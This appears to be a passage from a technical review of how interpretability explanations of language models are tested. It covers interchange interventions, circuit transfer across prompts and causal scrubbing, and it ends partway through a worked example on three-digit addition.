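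The paper's discussion section reports the failure but omits that it affects only the untrained model, which makes the result sound worse for trained networks than it is. The failure probably occurs because even random weights give each name a consistent pattern of activation. A flexible alignment can learn how to use the patterns it has seen, but this doesn't help with a new name. A trained model is more likely to represent the order of the names in a way that doesn't depend on which names they are.

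This result seems to conflict with the same paper's claim that its alignments generalise to unseen test data. However, the unseen data in the main experiment were new sentences with familiar names, so an alignment could score well by treating each name separately. Holding out a random sample of inputs is a weak test if the sample shares whatever the alignment has memorised. Even new inputs don't always expose the problem, since in the equality task the alignments for untrained networks scored over 80% on unseen vectors.

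I think the disjoint-names test is the paper's most useful result for anyone choosing inputs, although it covers only one model size, one layer and one algorithm. The test distinguished a trained network from a random one, but it didn't compare two algorithms on the same trained network, so we don't know whether a wrong algorithm would also have transferred to new names.

### Restricting the alignment

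Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks were common. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes early accounts on which a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects the states and transitions of the two. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. The paper warns that looser limits on the mapping may lead to too many claims about what a system represents, and argues that generalisation and prediction are the best setting for studying these questions.

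The most common restriction is to allow only linear alignments. Tests on networks with known algorithms support this, since linear alignments identified the right algorithm and non-linear ones didn't. In Pythia, the linear score also followed the model's ability to do the task. But a linear alignment can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear representations. They lean towards the linear interpretation of their Pythia results but say they can't justify it formally. The linear alignment sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the alignment may have partly learned the task itself.

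Linear maps aren't a complete safeguard either. The thought experiment in the later *Parasite Features* needs only a linear map to link the unused gender neuron to a direction that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues found such links between unrelated directions in pretrained models performing subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The direction that changes the output is one the model normally uses, unlike the dormant pathway Makelov and colleagues described, so a check for dormant components may miss the problem.

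*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts linear maps further, comparing networks only through maps that can't increase the length of a vector and so can't amplify a faint signal. It also notes that the alignment between a given pair of models is not unique.

Another option is to run the same search on a network with random weights, which Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recommend as a basic statistical test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 study that found apparently significant brain activity in a dead salmon shown photographs of people, because the researchers hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. For probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations, the test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

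The non-linear alignments in the main Pythia experiment would fail this test because they did as well on random networks as on trained ones. With disjoint names, the alignment for the trained model would pass. Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar", since it can reject an explanation that fits any network but can't distinguish between two explanations that fit the trained network better than a random one.

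Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In the logic-gate experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving out any part of the network, but they also consider accepting several explanations if all are useful for prediction and control.

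## What happened in trained networks when the inputs were widened or varied

The logic-gate experiments used the same four inputs throughout, and most tests on language models use sentences from one template. Several groups have tested explanations found on one set of inputs on a wider or different set. Some explanations held on only part of the new set, so a narrow test can make an explanation look more general than it is. In other cases, researchers found different circuits for different inputs, although the network was probably still computing the answer in the same way. Comparing circuits can therefore make one mechanism look like several.

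### Grouping the inputs that can be interchanged

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average, so a score of 0.78 could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right on some inputs and badly wrong on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for distinguishing these two cases.

They first discard the inputs that the network gets wrong, so that any failure is due to the explanation. They then test every pair of the remaining inputs in both directions, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source. Two inputs are interchangeable if both swaps give the output that the explanation predicts, for every variable in the simple model. The results form a graph in which each point is an input and lines join interchangeable pairs. If the explanation holds perfectly on some group of inputs, that group forms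 a clique, meaning that every two points in it are joined.

Finding the largest clique in a big graph is generally impractical, and a single noisy swap can break one. Li and colleagues therefore accept any group in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. Their search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn. It keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely joined, until any addition would take the group below 98%. The search keeps the largest group it finds, removes it from the graph and can then look for another. The inputs left at the end are those for which the explanation mostly fails.

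A high score inside one of these groups is partly guaranteed, because the search selected pairs that had already passed. Li and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, using either labels they wrote by hand or features of the network's activations. If the classifier works on new inputs, the groups probably reflect a real difference between inputs.

### A site that seems to hold the whole output

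Their first test used a task with a known answer. They trained GPT-2 small to read six symbols and output true or false. Three comparisons between symbols determine the answer: $o_1$ is true if the third and fifth symbols differ, $o_2$ if the first and sixth differ, and $o_3$ if the second and fourth match. The correct output is

$$o_5 = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$$

The network reached 99.7% accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested a deliberately crude hypothesis, that some site in the network holds $o_5$, without specifying any intermediate steps. Distributed alignment search found a site with almost perfect IIA at the final position and an earlier one, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

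Grouping the inputs by whether they could be interchanged at the earlier site produced two groups. In one, $o_1$ and $o_2$ were never both true, and in the other they were always both true. IIA was high within each group and low between the groups.

To work out the expected score if the earlier site carries only $o_3$, let $o_4$ be "$o_1$ and $o_2$" and suppose that it reaches the output by another route. After a swap at the site, the network combines the base's $o_4$ with the source's $o_3$. If the site held the whole output, as hypothesized, both values would come from the source.

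If $o_3$ is true in the source, both results are true and the test passes. If $o_3$ is false in the source, the test passes only when $o_4$ has the same value in the base and the source. Each comparison is true half the time, so if the three are independent, $o_4$ is true for a quarter of inputs. Two random inputs then agree on $o_4$ with probability $(1/4)^2 + (3/4)^2 = 10/16$. The expected IIA is

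$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{10}{16} = \frac{13}{16} \approx 0.81$$

The same calculation, split by group, gives:

| Value of $o_4$ in base and source | Share of pairs | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10/16 | 1 |
| Different | 6/16 | 1/2 |
| All pairs | 1 | 13/16 |

The observed 0.78 is close to this. A site with no effect on the output would score about 0.53, the probability that two random inputs have the same correct answer.

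If an investigator had tested only inputs on which $o_1$ and $o_2$ are not both true, $o_3$ and the output would have been perfectly correlated, and a site that carries only $o_3$ would have passed every test as the site of the output. These inputs make up three quarters of the total, so the restriction might not look severe. This is the two-input puzzle in a trained language model, except that here testing more ordinary inputs is enough to reveal the mistake.

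Li and colleagues used the result to improve the hypothesis by adding $o_4$ as a variable. They found one site for it with an almost perfect score and an earlier site with a partial score. Grouping the inputs by the earlier site produced a group in which $o_1$ was always false, and they concluded that the network computes $o_4$ from $o_1$ and $o_2$. The grouping is weaker evidence this time, because when $o_1$ is false, $o_4$ is false whatever $o_2$ is, so these inputs would be interchangeable whether the site carried $o_1$ or $o_2$. But a separate alignment search did locate $o_1$ at that site.

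They also conclude that the network doesn't use the rival formula "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", which gives the same output as theirs on every input. The site for $o_4$ supports this, since the rival formula has no such variable. Searching for a site that holds "$o_1$ or $o_3$" would test the rival more directly.

### Position in a list

The same method recovered a boundary that other researchers had already found by hand. Language models can answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and the foods they love. The usual explanation was that the model finds the clause that mentions pie, keeps its position in the list, and retrieves the name from that position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports that earlier studies found this described the model's behaviour well on lists of two or three clauses. The evidence was weaker on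 lists of seven.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 clauses. They designed pairs of inputs on which rival explanations predict different answers. In their example, the base list says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source list, Ann is in the second clause and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. They copy the activations at the last word of the source into the base run, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. What the model then outputs depends on what those activations carry:

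- **The position of the clause.** The answer is jam, from the second clause of the base.
- **The name in the question.** The answer is ale, which is what Ann loves in the base. They call this the lexical mechanism.
- **A pointer to the answer itself.** The answer is pie, which also appears in the base. They call this the reflexive mechanism.

If the swap has no effect, the answer is still tea. Each of the four possibilities gives a different answer, so a single output can distinguish them. With a list of two clauses, there are only two possible answers, so a single output could not distinguish all four possibilities.

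In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model given lists of 20 clauses, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms became more important there, and many of the remaining answers came from clauses close to the one that position predicted, as if the model had only an imprecise record of where the clause was. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

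Gur-Arieh and colleagues also varied the length of the list from 3 to 20 in two of the models. Position remained reliable at the ends and became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. Because a list of two or three clauses has at most one middle clause, the short-list experiments had tested the explanation almost entirely at the ends, where it works.

A model that combines all three mechanisms scored 0.95 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical output probabilities. The older explanation, which uses position alone, scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from guessing evenly among the clauses. Its score is especially low because it treats position as exact. A version that uses only position but allows it to be imprecise scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the clause the question asks for. So some of the improvement comes from the two extra mechanisms and some from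 no longer treating position as exact.

The combined explanation held up when the researchers varied the wording of the clauses. It also held up at first when they added irrelevant sentences between the clauses, but the lexical mechanism had weakened by the time they had added about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Position had almost no effect in the first half of the list, apart from the first clause.

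Li and colleagues applied their grouping method to the position explanation in the same small Gemma model. The model answered questions about lists of ten clauses, which described people filling containers with liquids, with over 98% accuracy. Only 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts were interchangeable. The largest group consisted mostly of questions about the first three clauses and the last one, and the remaining questions were mostly about the fourth to the ninth. The search found this boundary from the interventions alone, without being given the position of the clause each question was about.

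A rule that assigned new prompts to groups by position gave an IIA of 90% inside the better group, and 81% of that group's pairs were interchangeable. The second figure is lower because both swaps have to succeed, and 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder did better, with an IIA of 98% and 97% of pairs interchangeable. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a large set of rarely active features. Li and colleagues infer that the network itself encodes the difference between the groups. They may be right, but a classifier can also raise both figures by putting fewer doubtful inputs in the group.

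### When a swap should change nothing

Their last experiment examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents facts about cities. They looked for the part of the model's activations that represents the language people speak in a city, separately from its country, continent or time zone. They trained an alignment so that swapping this part between two cities would change the model's answer about language but not its answers about anything else.

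On new pairs the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were interchangeable. Grouping the inputs produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities had a very low IIA. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment separates a few large language clusters but doesn't represent language in general.

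The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. If both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer after the swap is English, which the model would have answered anyway. An alignment that picked out activations with no influence on the answer would still score almost 100% within any single language, and would fail whenever the two languages differ. The result therefore doesn't show that the explanation holds for English-speaking cities, or that the alignment found anything to do with language.

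The other two experiments don't have this problem. In the logic task, $o_3$ still varied within each group, and in the list experiment, the better group covered four different positions, so many of the swaps would pass only if they changed the answer.

### Prompts that an algorithm does not cover

An older example is the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which performs indirect object identification, the task of completing the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. Researchers had found 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words, and described them as carrying out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. This algorithm gives no answer when both names occur twice, although we might expect it to apply widely because it doesn't refer to the rest of the sentence.

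Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested such sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). In one variant they inserted "Mary was happy" before the last clause, so Mary and John both occur twice. In another they also added that Mary sat on a bench, so Mary, the correct name, occurs three times. They measured how strongly the network prefers the correct name to the wrong one, in log-odds, and did the same for the circuit alone, replacing the connections outside it with averages.

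| Prompts | Full network | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Correct name occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Correct name occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The network does worse on the new prompts but still usually gives the right answer. The circuit meant to explain it hardly does worse. On the last set of prompts, the circuit's preference for the right answer is more than two and a half times as strong as the network's.

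Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test procedure. The original circuit's only path into the heads that detect repeated names comes from the second mention of the wrong name. On the original prompts that is the only repeated name, so the other paths contribute little and leaving them out does no harm. On the new prompts the correct name is repeated too. The full network detects this and becomes less confident, but the circuit can't detect it because the investigators averaged away the paths that would carry the information. The circuit therefore always suppresses the wrong name, but only because of which connections the investigators disabled.

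Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. Each one contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 or 20 connections from the repeated mentions of the correct name. These circuits reproduced a little under 80% of the network's preference. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. Its components do, but the three-step algorithm generalises less well because it doesn't specify which repeated name to discard. Which name the network discards seems to depend partly on word order. Both the network and the new circuit do better when the correct name comes first, and one early head attends much more to whichever name came first.

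A circuit's output can differ from the network's even on prompts that fit the algorithm's assumptions. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases among ordinary sentences from the original template. It paired each of 1,000 test sentences with each of 1,000 other sentences, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, it measured how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the network's, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two agree exactly.

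The average was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64. In one sentence, Justin gives a kiss to Erica. The network correctly completed it with "Erica", but in several of the worst pairs the circuit preferred "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the sentence mentions something romantic. Six of the ten worst sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball and the template has only eight possible objects, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

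They tested two other circuits in the same way. One predicts the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function, and it also failed badly on some ordinary inputs. The other completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. It did much better, with an average of 2.09 and a worst case of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the network's. Those cases were predictable, because they combined a late year, which leaves few valid answers, with activations from a sentence about a very early year.

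The test was harsher than the one the circuits had originally passed. In the original test for the name task, the sentence that supplied the outside activations had the same place and object as the test sentence. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso restored that restriction, the average improved, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations from the average.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the circuit itself, because the score also depends on how investigators disable the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses this circuit to show how sensitive the score is to that choice. The circuit is defined by its connections, but the original test disabled whole components by replacing their outputs with averages. A drop on new prompts can therefore mean that the explanation has failed, that the method of disabling components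 behaves differently on those prompts, or both.

### Circuits found separately for each kind of prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) later returned to the name task in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tracing a separate circuit for each prompt rather than assuming one circuit for all prompts. For every relevant attention head, they identify "signals", the contributions from earlier components that make the head attend to a particular word. Removing these signals lowers the head's attention to that word below a threshold.

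The circuits fell into clear clusters according to the form of the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the cluster depended mainly on the order of the names, whereas in Pythia-160M smaller changes in wording mattered. The same heads often appeared in different clusters but received different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. When they translated the task into other languages, the components again stayed largely the same, but many of the signals were language-specific. An explanation that lists only heads would leave out these differences.

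In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another. They made 32 versions of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and searched for a circuit on each. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models, counting a failure only when the loss exceeded the measurement noise.

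Of 136 pairs of circuits, 43 had circuits that each worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. All nine pairs for repeating a sequence worked in both directions, and the seven that failed in both directions came from the name task and from questions about lists. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item of a list recovered 93% of the model's behaviour on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth item. This fits the finding that models rely on position to different degrees along a list.

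When a circuit works in only one direction, one version may need everything the other needs and something more. The seven pairs that fail in both directions, about 5% of the total, are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

Widening the inputs before searching for the circuit doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic questions with questions about lists in equal numbers and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. It recovered 92% of the model's behaviour on arithmetic and 70% on lists, at least as much as the circuits they had found for each task separately. Yet those separate circuits did badly on each other's task, scoring 12% and −17%, where a negative score means that the circuit does worse than disabling everything. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both of the separate circuits, 15% only to the arithmetic one and 55% only to the one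 for lists. The fact that one circuit covers both tasks is no reason to think that sums and lists share a mechanism, but researchers usually draw that conclusion from the same kind of score when all the prompts belong to a single task.

### Different circuits for common and rare words

The last few experiments changed the prompts in ways that might plausibly change the computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied only how common the prompt words were in the models' training text, which should matter much less. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after reading A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, a model should output D. The researchers matched the words for length and used only lower-case ones, since rare words also tend to be longer and more often capitalised.

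They used words from four frequency bands, plus a control set that mixed words from all four. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and ran each search three times, with fresh words each time. This gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised in their structure. Those for rarer words were slightly larger in the four bigger models. In all five models, two circuits from the same band shared more connections than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the largest model, only 15.4% of all the connections found appeared in all five conditions.

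But repeating the search on the *same* band also gave very different circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Almost all of the variation came from the search. Only 1–2% of the connections that appeared in just one band were found in all three repetitions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found only for one band had a function specific to that band. They took the connections common to all five conditions, added those found only for one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. The improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band the added connections came from, so connections found only for rare words, for example, did not mainly help with rare words. Adding the same number of random connections helped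 very little. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal activations between bands also indicated that the models represent common and rare words interchangeably for this task.

They call the mismatch "phantom specialization" and attribute it to the network having several redundant routes to the same result. The search removes connections one at a time, and once it has removed one route it has to keep another. Small differences in wording can determine which route survives. Exhaustive searches had found many valid circuits in toy networks, and here similar ambiguity appears in moderately sized language models.

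In the largest model, complete circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but those from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of what the others use. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't systematically larger, the common-word circuits mostly transferred better. In that task too, the circuits differed in structure, but connections specific to one band helped across bands.

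A finding of no difference means little if the test could not have detected one, so the researchers included a positive control. They trained small networks to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer instead, depending on a cue in the prompt. By disabling components directly, they confirmed that six of these networks used different groups of components for the two tasks. The same search and tests then detected a difference in both structure and function. The tests can therefore detect some differences, but copying and recalling are very different computations, so this result is only weak evidence that the tests would detect a subtle difference.

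A circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the main test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers found that connections specific to one band helped that band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others. This gap stayed roughly the same size as the models grew, while the general benefit rose from 12 points to 76. The gap shrank to 1.2 points or less when they disabled connections by setting them to zero instead of using activations from altered prompts. A small specialised contribution is therefore possible, but it can't explain why the circuits look so different. The researchers didn't examine whether individual features inside a component, or the same component at different word positions, handle common and rare words differently.

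The result agrees with Rai and colleagues' where the two overlap, since all their circuits for repeating a sequence also worked on each other's prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether a circuit from one of the clusters Franco and colleagues found would also work on prompts from another. The different signals may reflect different computations, as Franco and colleagues believe, but the clusters alone don't establish that.

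The testing method also affects whether such ambiguity is visible. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that appears in a circuit, including connections the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which hides most of the differences between circuits.

### Several sets of neurons that change the same answer

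Researchers also name individual neurons as the cause of a model's answer. The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons are needed to produce such a change and whether other neurons could also produce it. Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

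The questions had two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from the first step alone (who the main character is). In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the answers to 26 of 32 questions then began with the intermediate name ("Simba" in this example). Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

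The whole group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that made the model prefer the intermediate name had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question. For 17 of the 28 questions on which the full group succeeded, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce this preference alone. A researcher who found only one of these subsets would have had good experimental evidence for it and no reason to suspect that the other existed.

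Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which its preference for the right answer was weak, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results and presents the comparison as exploratory. The pattern is plausible because a weak preference is easier to overturn. The number of alternatives therefore partly measures the model's confidence and isn't a count of separate mechanisms. All the subsets come from 12 neurons that Yavuz selected for their individual effects, so sufficient sets that include other neurons may also exist.

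Each group had similar effects on rewordings of its own question. Its effect on other two-step questions was much weaker, shifting the model's preference by 9% to 18% of its original size, compared with 152% to 189% on its own question. Even the larger effect is partly disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also considerably reduced the preference for the right answer.

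A group of neurons can also transfer widely because it contains nothing specific to any of the inputs. In a smaller model, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, the reduction was 24%. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about a different capital, the preference did not change. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could not have carried the information about which city to name. The model's performance depended on that steady signal, and setting the neurons to zero removed it from every question.

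## How much confidence a score gives, and how to build a better test

A wrong explanation can score well even when the test includes inputs that could expose it, as long as those inputs are rare. In the two-input puzzle, the network copies X₁ to X₃ and X₃ to its output, while the wrong explanation names X₂ as the cause. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ no longer always agree, but differ on a share $e$ of inputs. When an investigator copies X₃ from a source into the run on a base, the network outputs the source's value of X₁, and the wrong explanation predicts the source's value of X₂. The prediction fails exactly when the two values differ in the source, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

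$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1 - e$$

If X₁ and X₂ differ on 1% of inputs, the wrong explanation scores 99%, because 99% of the test pairs cannot reveal the error. It scores 0% on the pairs whose source separates the two explanations.

### What a random sample can rule out

An investigator who draws 200 inputs at random may not draw any that separate the explanations. The chance of this is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, and the wrong explanation then scores 100%. The rarer the disagreement, the larger the sample has to be:

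| Share of inputs on which X₁ and X₂ differ | IIA of the wrong explanation | Chance that 200 inputs include none of these | Sample size for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | below one in a billion | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 82% | 2,995 |

More generally, if an explanation fails on a share $p$ of cases, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. After 200 successes and no failures, an investigator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5%.

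That only bounds how often the predictions fail, and the wrong explanation in the 1% case satisfies the bound. As evidence for one cause over the other, the 200 successes multiply the odds in favour of the explanation by about 7.5, because a correct explanation would always produce them and the wrong one would produce them 13% of the time. Testing one source in which X₁ and X₂ differ would show which cause is correct.

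The bound also assumes independent trials. In the puzzle the result depends only on the source, so the 40,000 ordered pairs that 200 inputs can form contain only 200 results, each repeated 200 times. Putting 40,000 into the formula would give an error rate below 0.0075%, which 200 results can't justify. If exactly one input separates the explanations, the 200 pairs that use it as the source fail together and the score drops to 99.5%; if none does, all 40,000 pairs pass. In other networks the result may depend on the base as well, and the extra pairs then add some information, though less than 40,000 independent trials would. Using each input in only one pair avoids the problem, but 200 pairs then require 400 inputs.

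Choosing the explanation after seeing the results weakens the bound further. Suppose an investigator tries 1,000 alignments on the same 200 inputs and keeps one that never fails. Because any of the 1,000 could have passed by luck, the 95% upper bound on the error rate rises from $3/n$ to about $9.9/n$, or from 1.5% to 5%. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a rotation continuously, so it considers far more than 1,000 candidates. The $3/n$ bound applies only to inputs that the search did not use.

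No sample, however large, can show how an explanation will score on inputs from outside the sampled distribution. If X₁ and X₂ always agree in the data, the wrong explanation will score 100% even on a million inputs. If X₁ and X₂ differ on 30% of the inputs the network receives later, the explanation's score on all the later inputs will be 70%.

### Causal scrubbing and errors that cancel

IIA checks each prediction before averaging, so every failure lowers the score at least slightly. A test that compares two averages can miss failures, because errors in opposite directions cancel. This can happen in causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

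Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, test an explanation by making changes that should make no difference if it is right. Suppose the explanation says that part A of a network records whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. This is true of both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on the second input should be an acceptable substitute for its activation on the first. If the explanation treats another part as irrelevant, that part's activation on any input should be an acceptable substitute. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, choosing each substitute at random from the permitted inputs.

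The investigator then compares the network's average loss, a measure of its error, before and after the swaps. Chan and colleagues express the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A result of 100% means the swaps left the average loss unchanged. An explanation in which every detail of every activation matters permits no swaps, so it always recovers 100%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't rule out all incorrect explanations.

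Whether the wrong explanation passes the test in the two-input puzzle depends on what the investigator can replace. The only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1). If the investigator can replace only whole inputs, any replacement with the same X₂ also has the same X₁, so the wrong explanation passes. But if the investigator can replace X₁ separately, the replacement value can be random, because the wrong explanation treats X₁ as irrelevant. The network's output is then right only half the time, and the explanation fails. Replacing X₁ separately amounts to running the network on (1,0) and (0,1), the inputs that were missing from the domain.

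*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 post, reports tests of the method on small computations whose workings are known. In the first, the computation adds four digits in a fixed order, and each of 24 explanations claims a different possible order. With 10,000 rounds of resampling, the correct explanation had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. Swapping the two digits that are added first correctly left the loss unchanged. Other changes increased the loss, which grew with the number of steps the explanation got wrong.

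Wrong orders fail because inputs that are equivalent under the explanation can have different real partial sums. Suppose the computation starts by adding the first two digits, but the explanation has it starting with the first and third. The inputs (3, 4, 2, 1) and (1, 9, 4, 0) are equivalent under the explanation, because 3 + 2 and 1 + 4 are both 5. But swapping the second input's real partial sum into the first replaces 7 with 10, which changes the first input's total from 10 to 13.

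The second test compares two extensionally equivalent calculations, which give the same true-or-false answer for every pair of digits from 1 to 9. The explanations with the right and wrong calculations both had a loss of 0, while random answers had a loss of 0.49. Within a single step of an explanation, causal scrubbing can only check which inputs give the same value, and the two calculations agree on that. A commenter pointed out that they agree only because both numbers have the same sign. For example, "x is greater than y" and "1/x is less than 1/y" are equivalent for positive numbers but disagree when x is 1 and y is −1.

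Another commenter noted that a more detailed explanation can avoid this problem. If an explanation treats sorting as one step, the test can't show which sorting algorithm the network uses. If the explanation divides a particular algorithm into several steps and matches each to a part of the network, a network that uses a different algorithm should fail the test.

The third test is more worrying, because the explanation gives different outputs from the network and still passes. The inputs are the four pairs of bits, all equally common, and the correct answer is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. The network simply returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The explanation claims that it returns the second bit. Causal scrubbing may therefore replace the first bit at random as long as the second stays the same:

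| Input | Correct answer | Network's output | Network's error | Average error after the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All inputs | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The swaps make the network worse on two inputs and better on the other two, leaving the average unchanged. This is the same mistake as in the two-input puzzle, but here the test includes all four inputs. Interchange interventions would reveal the mistake, since the wrong explanation's IIA over all 16 pairs is only 50%.

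The network in this example does no better than random answers, so the percentage of loss recovered is zero divided by zero. A second example avoids this problem. The task is to add several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and the network's answer is always 2 too high. According to the explanation, the last number is irrelevant. Replacing it at random leaves the error at 2 in half of cases, reduces it to 0 in a quarter and raises it to 4 in the other quarter. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random answers, so the wrong explanation recovers 100% of the loss.

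The post recommends looking at the loss on each input. In the XOR example, the loss changes by 0.5 on every input, and in the addition example the change averages 1 if increases and decreases aren't allowed to cancel. One commenter proposed comparing the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original network's, ignoring the correct answers. Another replied that this would penalise an explanation for missing random interference that doesn't affect average performance, when the investigator may only want to explain average performance. The first commenter answered that something harmless on average for these inputs may be crucial, or damaging, on others. This argument seems stronger for anyone who wants to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs.

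A commenter who helped write up causal scrubbing suggested thinking of it as a way to compute one prediction that follows from the explanation, which is that all these swaps will leave the average unchanged. On this view, passing means only that this prediction came true, but "false hypotheses can make true predictions". The commenter regretted presenting the method as a test of explanations.

### Writing down the rivals first

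In a random sample, the candidate explanations agree on many of the pairs, so those pairs can't distinguish between them. An investigator who lists the candidates beforehand can calculate what each one predicts for a given pair and keep the pairs on which the predictions differ. These are called discriminating inputs, and a well-chosen one can separate many candidates at once.

Take a network that adds three digits, and suppose we want to know what it stores at an internal location L₁. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 6, 9) as the source, swapping L₁ gives a different output under each of five explanations:

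| What L₁ holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two digits | 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 |
| The sum of the first and third digits | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 |
| The sum of the last two digits | 1 + 6 + 9 = 16 |
| The sum of all three digits | 4 + 6 + 9 = 19 |
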